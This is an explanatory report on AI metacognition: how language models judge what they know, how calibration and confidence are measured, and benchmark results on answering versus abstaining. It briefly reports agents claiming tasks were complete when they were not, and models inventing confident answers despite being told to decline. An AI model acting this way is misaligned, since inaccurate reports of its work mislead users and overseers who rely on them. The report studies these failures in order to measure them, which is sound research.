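# Whether AI systems can accurately judge the limits of their own knowledge

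## What does it mean to know the limits of one's knowledge?

Language models are computer programs that produce text. People use them to answer questions and carry out tasks, but every model has some that it cannot handle. Metaknowledge is knowledge of what one does and does not know, and of what one can and cannot do. A model with metaknowledge could tell its users which requests to take elsewhere. A self-assessment is any judgement a model gives about its own knowledge or ability, whether in words, numbers or choices.

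Asking for a little-known person's birthday is a simple test of whether a model knows the limits of its knowledge. The model can give the right date, invent one, or say that it does not know. OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* sorts responses to any question with a single right answer into the same three groups, which it calls accurate responses, errors and abstentions. An abstention is a response in which the model declines to answer a question or attempt a task. In the research paper of the same name, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) tried the birthday question in May 2025 on DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model. They asked for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told the model to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

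The instruction invited the model to abstain, but it gave a date anyway, despite having no reliable one to offer. That behavior needs explaining, although asking one question three times of a model that newer ones have since replaced cannot show how often such errors happen.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model takes the text so far, including the user's question, and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Software then picks a token at random, with likelier tokens picked more often, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This random selection, called sampling, is why the same question can get different answers, and on long tasks the differences can be large. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but they produce that reasoning in the same way.

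Sampling also hides from the reader how much probability the model gave to its answer. If a model gives one date a probability of 99%, it will nearly always output that date. If it spreads the probability thinly over a hundred dates, it will still output one of them, and the user will see an answer such as "15-06" that looks just as definite.

The probabilities come from training. In the long first phase, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that this phase favours a plausible continuation over a true one, so when the model lacks a fact, the most likely continuation is still a fluent answer that looks confident. For example, a person's name doesn't reveal their birthday, so a model can learn birthdays only from its training text. Kalai and colleagues predict that if 20% of the birthdays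 in that text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained will invent answers for at least 20% of birthday facts.

Their argument connects producing statements with judging them. Take a test set in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors, chosen at random. Let the model act as the judge: a statement passes if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors that exist. Write V for the number of valid statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

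error rate of the model's own output ≥ 2 × (error rate of the judge) − V/E − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between the probabilities that the model and the training text give to all the statements that pass. The paper argues that this gap is small after pretraining. V/E is also small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the judge does no better than a coin toss, it is wrong half the time and the right-hand side comes close to 1, so almost everything the model outputs about such facts will be false. Errors are still avoidable, since a program that always outputs "I don't know" makes none, but such a program is useless as a predictor of text.

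Post-training is the stage after pretraining in which developers train a model to follow instructions, reason and behave as they intend. They can use it to teach the model to abstain when it doesn't know an answer, but it can also encourage guessing. Many standard tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". On such a test, a random guess at someone's birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero, so a developer who tunes a model for high scores is training it to guess.

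### Facts, tasks and overall ability

The birthday question concerns a single fact. By the time anyone asks, training has more or less determined whether the model can reliably produce the date.

Knowing the relevant facts does not guarantee success at a task. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the correct answer is 1. The question contains every letter that needs counting, so the model had the information it needed but failed to count correctly. In longer tasks, such as repairing a fault in a large program, the outcome also depends on what turns up along the way, some of which nobody can know at the start. A model that accurately judges which facts it knows could therefore still misjudge which tasks it will finish.

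A model may also make claims about its general abilities, such as that it translates well from Finnish or is unreliable at counting letters. Such a claim covers thousands of possible questions, so it can be true in general but misleading about a particular question. For example, a model that is weak at chemistry may still know the melting point a user needs.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, makes a similar distinction. It lists the mental abilities that a generally intelligent system should have. Under metacognition, the knowledge and regulation of one's own thinking, it lists knowledge of one's limitations separately from knowledge of what is in one's memory. Another entry covers estimating whether a particular action will succeed or a particular response is correct. A system could have the first two kinds of knowledge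 while idle, but it makes these estimates while working on a task.

Testing whether a model knows its limits also requires deciding what counts as the model. Companies usually deploy a model inside software that can search the web, run code or call other programs. Burnell and colleagues argue that testers should evaluate the whole system, but concede that the measured intelligence then depends on the surrounding software. The same difficulty applies to self-assessment. "I do not know this person's birthday" may be true of the model yet misleading from a system that could look the date up in seconds. A system's judgement of whether it can answer a question should therefore assume the same tools it will have when it tries.

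### Before the attempt and after it

Psychologists studied these judgements in people long before language models existed. In 1965 Josef Hart showed by experiment that when people cannot recall something, their feeling of knowing it reliably indicates whether they will be able to remember it. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the child psychologist John Flavell later coined the word "metacognition", along with "metamemory", by analogy with "metalanguage", a language for talking about language. Accounts differ on the date. The encyclopedia cites a 1979 paper, but Flavell was already defining the word in 1976, and Georghiades (2004), in *From the general to the situated*, reviewed "three decades of metacognition", which puts the beginning in the early 1970s.

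Researchers on language models most often borrow the framework in *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990). One of its distinctions is between in-advance judgements, which are estimates of success made before attempting a question or task, and after-the-fact judgements, which are estimates of correctness made once there is an answer or solution. Nelson and Narens call these prospective and retrospective. Their example of an in-advance judgement is a television quiz contestant who hits the buzzer before having the answer ready. In experiments, people could judge fairly accurately whether they would be able to recall an answer, and they did so faster than they could recall it, so they cannot have made the judgement simply by recalling the answer first.

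A language model can judge its ability to answer a question before it tries, or judge its answer afterwards, and these judgements rest on different evidence. Before the attempt it has only the question, while afterwards it also has an answer to inspect and sometimes to test, as when an agent runs the program it has just written. The later judgement should often be better for that reason, but an answer can also mislead. When people reason in a hurry, an answer can seem correct to them because it came easily. The two judgements also serve different decisions. An estimate in advance helps to decide whether to start a task or give it to someone else, whereas an estimate afterwards comes when the time and money are already spent. During a long task, a model can also judge whether the work is still on course.

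Nelson and Narens further divided the predictions people make when learning new material into three kinds: how hard an item will be to learn, whether they will later remember something they can recall now, and whether they know something they cannot recall at the moment. These predictions did not correlate highly with one another. If human self-assessment is several separate abilities, there is little reason to assume that a model that does well on one kind of judgement will do well on the others.

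### Monitoring and control

Koriat (2000), a psychologist who worked on the feeling of knowing, distinguishes monitoring, the assessment of one's own knowledge, from control, the processes that use that assessment. In Flavell's examples from 1976, noticing that A is harder to learn than B is monitoring, and deciding to check C before accepting it as a fact comes close to control.

Nelson and Narens described metacognition as having two levels. The lower level does the work, such as remembering or reading, and the upper level holds a simplified model of the lower. In monitoring, information flows from the lower level to the upper. In control, it flows from the upper level to the lower, and a system can have either one without the other. They compared a system that monitors without control to a time traveller who can watch history but not affect it.

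Control can only be as good as the monitoring it relies on. In one experiment, students studied each item on a list until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but on the later test they recalled only 49% of the items. Their decision to stop studying was reasonable given what they believed, but they had misjudged how well they knew the items.

A language model can fail at either monitoring or control. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) judge the evidence for control to be weaker than the evidence for monitoring. A model may have information about the quality of its answer but fail to act on it reliably. The birthday case fits both explanations. Perhaps nothing inside DeepSeek-V3 marked the date as unknown, or perhaps something did, but training had taught the model to produce a date anyway. The three wrong answers alone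 cannot show which explanation is right, and each would require a different remedy.

*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, found no agreed definition of metacognition for language models, and found that many authors use the word for any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output. A model can revise an answer because it was prompted to, without having detected anything wrong. When interpreting any reported result, it helps to know what the model was judging and whether that judgement changed what it did next.

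The consequences of mistakes in these judgements have changed. *Language Models* (2023) describes a 2023 case in which a federal judge fined two lawyers whose ChatGPT-written filing cited precedents that did not exist. Stanford researchers have since found that the newest models almost never invent references, according to Vladimir Gubailovsky's TechInsider report, *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*. But people now hand models whole jobs, and an agent, a model that acts through software tools, has to judge when to check something and when the work is finished. Van Duijn and colleagues cite agents that reported tasks as complete when the state of the computer showed otherwise. A user who trusts such a report may not discover the error for some time. In medicine, Liu and colleagues note that when the evidence conflicts or a patient's record has gaps, the useful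 response is "I don't know", followed by referral to a clinician.

### Accurate self-assessment and self-knowledge

Suppose a weather service forecasts a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, and it rains on seventy of them. Its stated confidence matches its record, a property called calibration. The service can achieve this by understanding air pressure, cloud and wind, without knowing anything about itself.

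A language model could judge accurately what it knows without any information about its own contents, just by sensing which questions are hard. Most people and most models know the capital of France, and few know the birthday of a particular computer scientist. A model that expressed high confidence about the capital and low confidence about the birthday would therefore usually be right about itself. In this report, self-knowledge means more than accurate self-assessment. The assessment must also rest on facts about the particular model.

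Two models may have read roughly the same text, though only one has seen Kalai's birthday often enough to reproduce it. If each gives its answer a 5% chance of being right, that estimate is reasonable for obscure birthdays in general but too low for the model that can reproduce this one. The stronger claim requires self-knowledge, which would lead the models to give different estimates because only one of them can reproduce the date.

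People rely on both sorts of evidence. Koriat and colleagues distinguished monitoring based on experience, such as the feeling that a name is on the tip of the tongue, from monitoring based on beliefs about one's abilities. Those beliefs can come from other people. According to the encyclopedia, the stereotype that men are better at mathematics shapes students' confidence, whatever their actual skill. A language model has also learned from what other people wrote, including many descriptions of what language models can and cannot do, and it can repeat those descriptions whether or not they apply to it.

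Burnell and colleagues remark that knowledge of one's own abilities could be considered a special case of knowledge about the world, in which case the distinction between them may not be deep. In a sense they are right, since a model's inability to reproduce a certain date is a fact like any other. But general knowledge of which dates are obscure is not enough to establish that fact about a particular model. For everyday questions, a user may not care where a well-calibrated confidence estimate comes from. The source starts to matter when a model is unusual, for instance because its developers have just trained it on a hospital's own records. The difficulties other models have are then a poor guide to what this one knows, and a self-assessment based only on those difficulties will be wrong about the questions for which the hospital wanted the model.

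## How is self-assessment measured?

To measure how well a model judges its own answers, researchers need to know how confident the model was in each answer and whether the answer was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that most existing tests already provide both. Yet they found no calibration results in the public reports on nine widely used models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Researchers who do measure calibration use different methods to obtain and score confidence, and these choices can change how well calibrated a model appears.

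### Confidence from token probabilities

A language model gives every token a probability, so researchers can compute a confidence score from the tokens in an answer. Multiplying those probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer. Each extra token lowers the product, so researchers often correct for length by taking the T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.648 and the corrected score is about 0.87.

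This method needs access to the model's probabilities, which some companies do not provide. It also mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. A model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", so each answer looks doubtful even though both name the same man. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic, avoided the wording problem by listing lettered options and reading only the probability of each letter.

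Post-training can distort the probabilities too. One of Kadavath and colleagues' models looked badly miscalibrated after training on human feedback, though flattening all its probabilities by the same fixed amount largely corrected this. Written reasoning has a similar effect. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, found that the reasoning reaches a conclusion before the final answer, which makes the answer's tokens very probable whether or not the answer is right.

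For questions without listed options, Kadavath and colleagues used a measure called P(True). They had the model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was "True" or "False". P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True". Without worked examples in the prompt, it was poorly calibrated and usually stayed near 50%. It improved when the prompt included examples, and on short questions it also improved when the model could see several other answers it had produced. Models judged their own answers less accurately than those of smaller models, perhaps because the errors a model makes tend to be ones it also rates as plausible.

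P(IK), the probability that "I know", is a judgement the model makes before any answer is proposed. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training data. They then trained the model, with an extra output attached, to predict the label from the question alone. The method requires many marked answers, and its calibration was often poor on kinds of question missing from the training data. It also measures whether the model succeeds, which it can do without knowing the answer. AI researcher Owain Evans suggested the example of asking for a composite integer between 1 and 100, which a program that picks numbers at random will get right about three times in four.

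A probe is a small classifier trained to estimate a quantity, such as the likelihood that an answer is correct, from a model's internal activity. Training one leaves the model unchanged but requires access to that activity and a set of answers marked correct or incorrect. A probe can fail on questions unlike those it was trained on. A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the model.

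### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is. This works with any model that produces text, and users can also see the stated confidence. But Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that this method combines two abilities, since a model may have information about its own uncertainty and still express it badly in words or numbers.

Models asked to state their confidence as a number tend to repeat a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to answer questions and rate their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. For every model, its three most common numbers made up more than 78% of the replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of its answers, but only 79% of those answers were right. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the models' replies still clustered near the top. A reply of 90 therefore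 can't be taken as a careful estimate of a 90% chance of being right. If models use phrases such as "fairly sure" instead, someone must also decide what number each phrase stands for.

It also matters when the model is asked for its estimate. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) used one prompt before the attempt and another after it. In the first, the model sees only the problem and is told to estimate its likelihood of solving it, without solving it. In the second, the model sees the problem with its own answer and estimates how likely that answer is to be correct. *CALIBER* (2026) argues that the two estimates have different targets. If a model solves a problem in 20 of 30 attempts, the ideal estimate before an attempt is 67%. After an attempt, a perfect judge would give 100% to a right answer and 0% to a wrong one.

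### Agreement among repeated answers

Another approach is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai indicate uncertainty that no single answer would show. Researchers can measure output consistency, the share of samples that give the same answer, and use it as a confidence score.

Simple matching fails when the same answer comes in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. Their method samples ten answers and uses a language model to check whether each one implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" do, so they go in the same group. If p is the share of answers in a group, then

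semantic entropy = − sum over groups of p × log p

When all the answers fall into one group, the entropy is 0. Kalai's three birthdays form three groups, each with a third of the answers, so the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. High entropy means the model's answer depends on chance. This version doesn't require token probabilities, so it can be used when only a model's text is available.

The main weakness of semantic entropy is that it misses consistent errors. If a model repeats a popular misconception in all ten sampled answers, its semantic entropy is zero. The method can also group answers incorrectly. In one case it reported uncertainty because some answers gave the date "1 October 1998" and others only "1998". A model can look uncertain when a question has many right answers, for example if it correctly names a different composite number each time. Using agreement as a measure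 of confidence also assumes that the spread of sampled answers matches the model's uncertainty. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) found in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that rewording a question without changing its meaning shifted this kind of confidence by an average of 16 percentage points.

### Choices

Researchers can also infer confidence from what a model does, such as declining to answer a question. Liu and colleagues describe games, adapted from research on animals, that don't require the model to report its confidence. A model does better in these games if it uses information about its own certainty.

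However, a model's choice also depends on what is at stake. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 tasks with two possible answers, and in some prompts they warned that one answer was risky to give. In most cases the models became more reluctant to give it. A refusal can therefore reflect caution or a habit learned in post-training, as well as doubt. It also doesn't show whether the model would have been right. To find out, testers have to ask the question again and require an answer.

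### Calibration and discrimination

Once every answer has a confidence score and a mark, there are several ways to summarise them. Expected calibration error, or ECE, compares stated confidence with the rate of success. It sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

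ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × (size of the gap between accuracy and confidence)

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence in each answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It can be calculated without grouping answers into bins by confidence. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A model can minimise its expected score only by reporting its true chance of being right.

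The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose two models each get six of ten questions right. Model A gives 60% confidence for every answer. Model B gives 95% for each of its six right answers and 75% for each of its four wrong ones. There are 6 × 4 = 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one.

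| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 1.0 × (0.60 − 0.60) = 0 | 0.6 × (1 − 0.95) + 0.4 × (0.75 − 0) = 0.33 |
| Brier score | 0.6 × 0.40² + 0.4 × 0.60² = 0.24 | 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.75² = 0.2265 |
| AUROC | 24 ties, each counting half: 12/24 = 0.5 | 24 of 24 pairs in the right order = 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches its success rate over many answers, but its confidence doesn't show which four answers are wrong. Model B is badly calibrated because it gives 75% confidence to answers that are always wrong. Its confidence still separates errors from successes, which is what "knows when it is wrong" means, so anyone who trusts only its answers above 90% will avoid every error.

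The models also differ in how easily a developer could fix them. If B's pattern holds on new questions, a developer can make its scores perfectly calibrated without changing the model, by reading 95% as 100% and 75% as 0%. No such conversion can separate A's right answers from its wrong ones, because A gives them all the same number.

The Brier scores are close because the Brier score rewards both A's good calibration and B's good discrimination, and in this example the two advantages nearly cancel out. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of confidence in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also reports average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when a model is overconfident overall. For B this is 0.87 − 0.60 = 0.27. It is smaller than B's ECE because B is slightly underconfident about its right answers,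 which offsets part of its overconfidence about the wrong ones.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration or discrimination matters more in practice. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration because it doesn't measure whether confidence matches accuracy. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, recommends choosing models by how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The better choice depends on who uses the confidence score. A patient who reads "75% sure" will take it at face value and needs calibration. A company that withholds doubtful answers can set its own cut-off from past results, so it needs discrimination.

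Cacioli measured how much withholding less confident answers improves the accuracy of four small open models, using token probabilities as confidence. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Base from 48% to 74%. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct started out the most accurate of the four but gained the least, rising from 63% to 80%.

Researchers also use AUROC to compare ways of obtaining confidence. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, Farquhar and colleagues found an average of 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.70 for P(True), and about 0.69 for both a probe and entropy without grouping by meaning. Those models date from 2023, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the ranking may not hold for stronger models. Matta and colleagues found a much wider gap between methods when they put 1,500 short factual questions to Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, a reasoning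 model from Alibaba. AUROC was 0.825 for agreement among 16 samples, 0.596 for P(True), and 0.559 for stated confidence.

The model almost always stated a confidence close to certainty, even for answers that contradicted one another. A model's confidence in all the different answers to a question should add up to 1, but on average the total was off by about 5. Judged by its stated confidence alone, this model would seem barely able to recognise its errors, although its repeated answers carried a good deal of information about them.

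### Separating self-assessment from skill

AUROC tends to rise when a model gets better at the task itself, which is a drawback in a measure of self-assessment. *The future of metacognition research* notes the same problem in studies of people. For example, when a program sorts mostly clear film reviews into positive and negative, its few errors come mainly from borderline reviews, where the evidence is visibly weak. If every review is ambiguous, its right answers also rest on weak evidence, and even an ideal judge would struggle to tell them from the errors.

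Psychologists deal with this using signal detection theory, which describes how an observer tells two kinds of thing apart. Skill at the task is called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"). For the film reviews, the hit rate is the share of positive reviews that the program labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative reviews that it labels positive. Then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

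where z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give roughly 1 − (−1) = 2.

Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. If d′ is 2 and meta-d′ is 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75, meaning the confidence ratings reflect only some of the information behind the answers. A ratio of 1 means they reflect all of it. A ratio above 1 means confidence drew on information that did not affect the answer, as when a person notices a mistake just after making it.

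Servajean and Servajean calculated M-ratios for their three models on three tasks, with at least 10,000 trials for each combination. The models judged whether a film review was positive, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the". The M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so confidence was informative but always short of ideal. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, AUROC changed from task to task along with skill, while the M-ratio did not change significantly. Mistral-Medium-2508 had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC on speech and writing than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had on reviews. The researchers picked that pair to show that the two measures can disagree, but when they compared models on the same task, the measures mostly agreed.

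The M-ratio suits only tasks with two possible answers. A question such as "When was Kalai born?" has many, so it yields no hit and false-alarm rates for calculating d′. Some researchers have instead calculated d′ from the confidence scores of right and wrong answers. Cacioli did so in an earlier version of the paper but withdrew those results in 2026. With this method, d′ and meta-d′ come from the same table, so their ratio stays near 1 whatever the model does. Liu and colleagues' survey still relies on the withdrawn figures.

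Cacioli's objection also applies to Dai and Wang, who used a similar calculation to conclude that a scale from 0 to 20 works better than one from 0 to 100. Their finding that models favour a few round numbers does not depend on that calculation.

Instead of the M-ratio, Cacioli uses the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct that knowing the model's confidence removes. This share is 0 for model A and 1 for model B. It can be calculated for any kind of question, but it does not remove the influence of skill, which the M-ratio tries to do. No measure is perfect, even in studies of people. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large sets of human data and found that many depended strongly on task performance.

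### How scores mislead

Some scores can improve just because a model becomes more accurate, even if its self-assessment hasn't changed. If a model always gives 95% confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.35 when it is right 60% of the time, but only 0.05 when it is right 90% of the time. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns of this effect. The Brier score has the same weakness, and falls from 0.36 to 0.09 in this example.

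Very low accuracy can also make a model's self-assessment look better than it is. Kadavath and colleagues found that small models got good Brier scores on programming problems because almost all of their programs failed, so low confidence was usually right. A fair baseline is a forecaster who always gives the average success rate, p. That forecaster's Brier score is p × (1 − p), which is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. Model B, at 0.2265, is only slightly better than this baseline, and the model that always gives 95% is slightly worse, even after its accuracy improves.

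The mix of questions can matter just as much. Matta and colleagues stress that calibration depends on both the model and the set of questions. If model A always reports 60% confidence and gets nine of ten history questions and three of ten chemistry questions right, it is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 30 points in each subject.

Discrimination also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a test contains 100 capital cities and 100 obscure birthdays. A model gets 95 of the capitals and 5 of the birthdays right, and gives 95% confidence to every capital and 5% to every birthday. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.95, but its AUROC within each group is 0.5 because its confidence only distinguishes capitals from birthdays. Reporting results separately for each kind of question would show this.

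ECE can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated when its bins contain few answers. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 60% confidence to ten answers, its measured accuracy on them will differ from 60% by about 12 points on average, purely by chance. ECE averages the absolute sizes of these gaps, so they do not cancel out across bins. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore uses bins with equal numbers of answers, so that none is nearly empty.

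ECE also depends on the number of bins. With two bins, below and above 50%, all ten of model B's answers fall into the same bin, and the model's ECE drops from 0.33 to 0.27. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a method that chooses the number of bins from the data.

Other measures need large samples as well. Rahnev corrupted 2% of people's confidence ratings to test how much each of the 17 measures would change. With 400 trials, the average drop was about as large as the ordinary fluctuation in the scores, but with 50 trials it was only a third the size of the fluctuation. Liu and colleagues note that some studies in which language models outperformed people at this kind of judgement used fewer than 50 examples.

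Marking errors can distort results as much as noise can. Cacioli's automatic marker missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's, mainly because it failed to recognise them inside longer sentences. After Cacioli corrected this, Mistral-7B fell from first to third of the four models in how informative its confidence was. The apparent tendency for less accurate models to have more informative confidence also disappeared.

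Results depend on the wording of the prompt as well as the choice of scale. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced an option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", the models chose it too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration got worse. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the same answer comes from the user. If a result holds for only one wording, it may be due more to the prompt than to the model.

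In-advance judgements are hard to test in reasoning models. *Beyond Calibration* tells the model not to solve the problem, but the model may do so anyway in its reasoning. If it then gives 95% confidence, it has made an after-the-fact judgement, and a good score is no evidence that it can forecast. Requiring the number before the reasoning begins helps, and *CALIBER* does this for its early estimate. P(IK) is also measured before the model writes anything, at the end of the question. Even then, a model may work out an easy sum while it processes the question. It cannot repair a large program that way, so for long tasks an estimate given before any reasoning is much closer to a true forecast.

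## Do models know which questions they can answer?

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested four of Anthropic's language models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models had only been pretrained. On multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench and MMLU, the largest model was well calibrated when the prompt listed lettered options. Calibration improved with size in almost every case, and improved further when the prompt included a few worked examples. However, a model's accuracy on a BIG-Bench task did not predict its calibration on that task.

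Multiple-choice questions only require a model to compare the listed options. Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge their own answers to trivia questions, arithmetic, school maths problems, programming tasks and passages with the last word missing. Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. This advantage grew with model size, which suggests that the models' ability to check answers improved faster than their ability to produce them.

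Estimating P(IK), which a model does before it has any answer, was the harder test. The researchers trained the 52-billion-parameter model to make this estimate using only trivia questions, then tested it on other kinds of question. They repeated this after training on four kinds of question. The table gives the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

| Kind of question | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
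|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing last word | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Some of what the model learned from trivia carried over to arithmetic, but very little carried over to predicting missing words, where it gave low estimates for nearly every question. On arithmetic, its estimates ranked the questions well but were inaccurate, with a Brier score of 0.194, compared with 0.042 once arithmetic was part of the training. More varied training also helped on school maths, which was in neither training set, though it changed the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

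Useful information in the prompt also raised the estimates. When the question was which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model's estimated chance of knowing the answer was 18%. Putting an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%, although the training had included no such articles. On maths problems, good hints raised P(IK) more than misleading ones, and hints meant for a different problem lowered it.

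To test whether P(IK) depended on the particular model, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. On the 650 trivia questions that only model A got right, A's average estimate was 46% and B's was 41%. On the 826 that only B got right, B's was 48% and A's was 41%. Each model was therefore more confident on the questions that only it got right, but by only about six points on average. The estimates seem to have depended mostly on something the models shared, such as an estimate of how hard each question was.

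### Right, wrong or declined

Kadavath and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for models with post-training, which are the ones people now use. Users of these models see an answer or a refusal, not a P(IK). In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of how models choose between answering and refusing, and their firm, Artificial Analysis, has run it on new models ever since.

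The original test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A software agent wrote them from authoritative sources and revised or discarded ambiguous ones. Models answer without web search or other tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than getting the answer wrong. Another model marks each response as right, partly right, wrong or declined. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong.

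Three scores come out of this:

accuracy = right ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (all questions − right)

index = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, which also include those it declined or answered partially. The index adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer, and gives zero for declining. A model with probability p of being right therefore scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average by answering. This is above zero only when p is above 50%, so a model that judged its own chances perfectly would decline every question below that threshold.

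In November 2025, only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested had an index above zero, the score a program would get by declining every question. The table below compares some of their results with later ones, ending with Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as it stood in December 2026. Any two of the scores determine the others, so some figures are calculated from rounded published ones and may be off by a few points.

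| Model | Date | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | Nov 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Nov 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Spring 2026 | 55% | 22% | 49% | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sept 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
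| Claude Fable 5.2 | Dec 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

The last row comes from a harder set of questions, which Artificial Analysis created in October 2026 by removing those that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, but Anthropic's Fable 5.2 still got 79% right. Models had probably not just memorised the published questions, since the average index across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between public and private questions.

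### Why a model that knows more can invent more

A model's accuracy depends on what it knows, while its hallucination rate depends on what it does when it doesn't know, so the two need not improve together. In November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a better index score than GPT-5, even though GPT-5, a much larger model, got more than twice as many questions right. GPT-5 gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 26% for Haiku.

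GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro make a cleaner comparison because they knew about the same amount. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model in April 2026, at 57%, with Gemini two points behind. But GPT-5.5 declined or partly answered only about 6% of the questions, compared with Gemini's 23%. Per hundred questions, it gave two more right answers than Gemini and 15 more wrong ones. That is far worse than the even odds at which guessing starts to help, and the prompt had instructed both models to decline when in doubt.

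A model can have a high hallucination rate even if it judges its own knowledge well. For example, two perfectly calibrated models might answer whenever they are 90% sure and decline otherwise. One is 90% sure of its answers to 50 questions out of 100. It gets 45 right and 5 wrong and declines 50, so its hallucination rate is 5/55, or 9%. The other knows more and is 90% sure of all 100 answers. It gets 90 right and 10 wrong and declines none, so its hallucination rate is 10/10, or 100%. Both models judge themselves equally well and apply the same standard, but the second has no questions it should decline.

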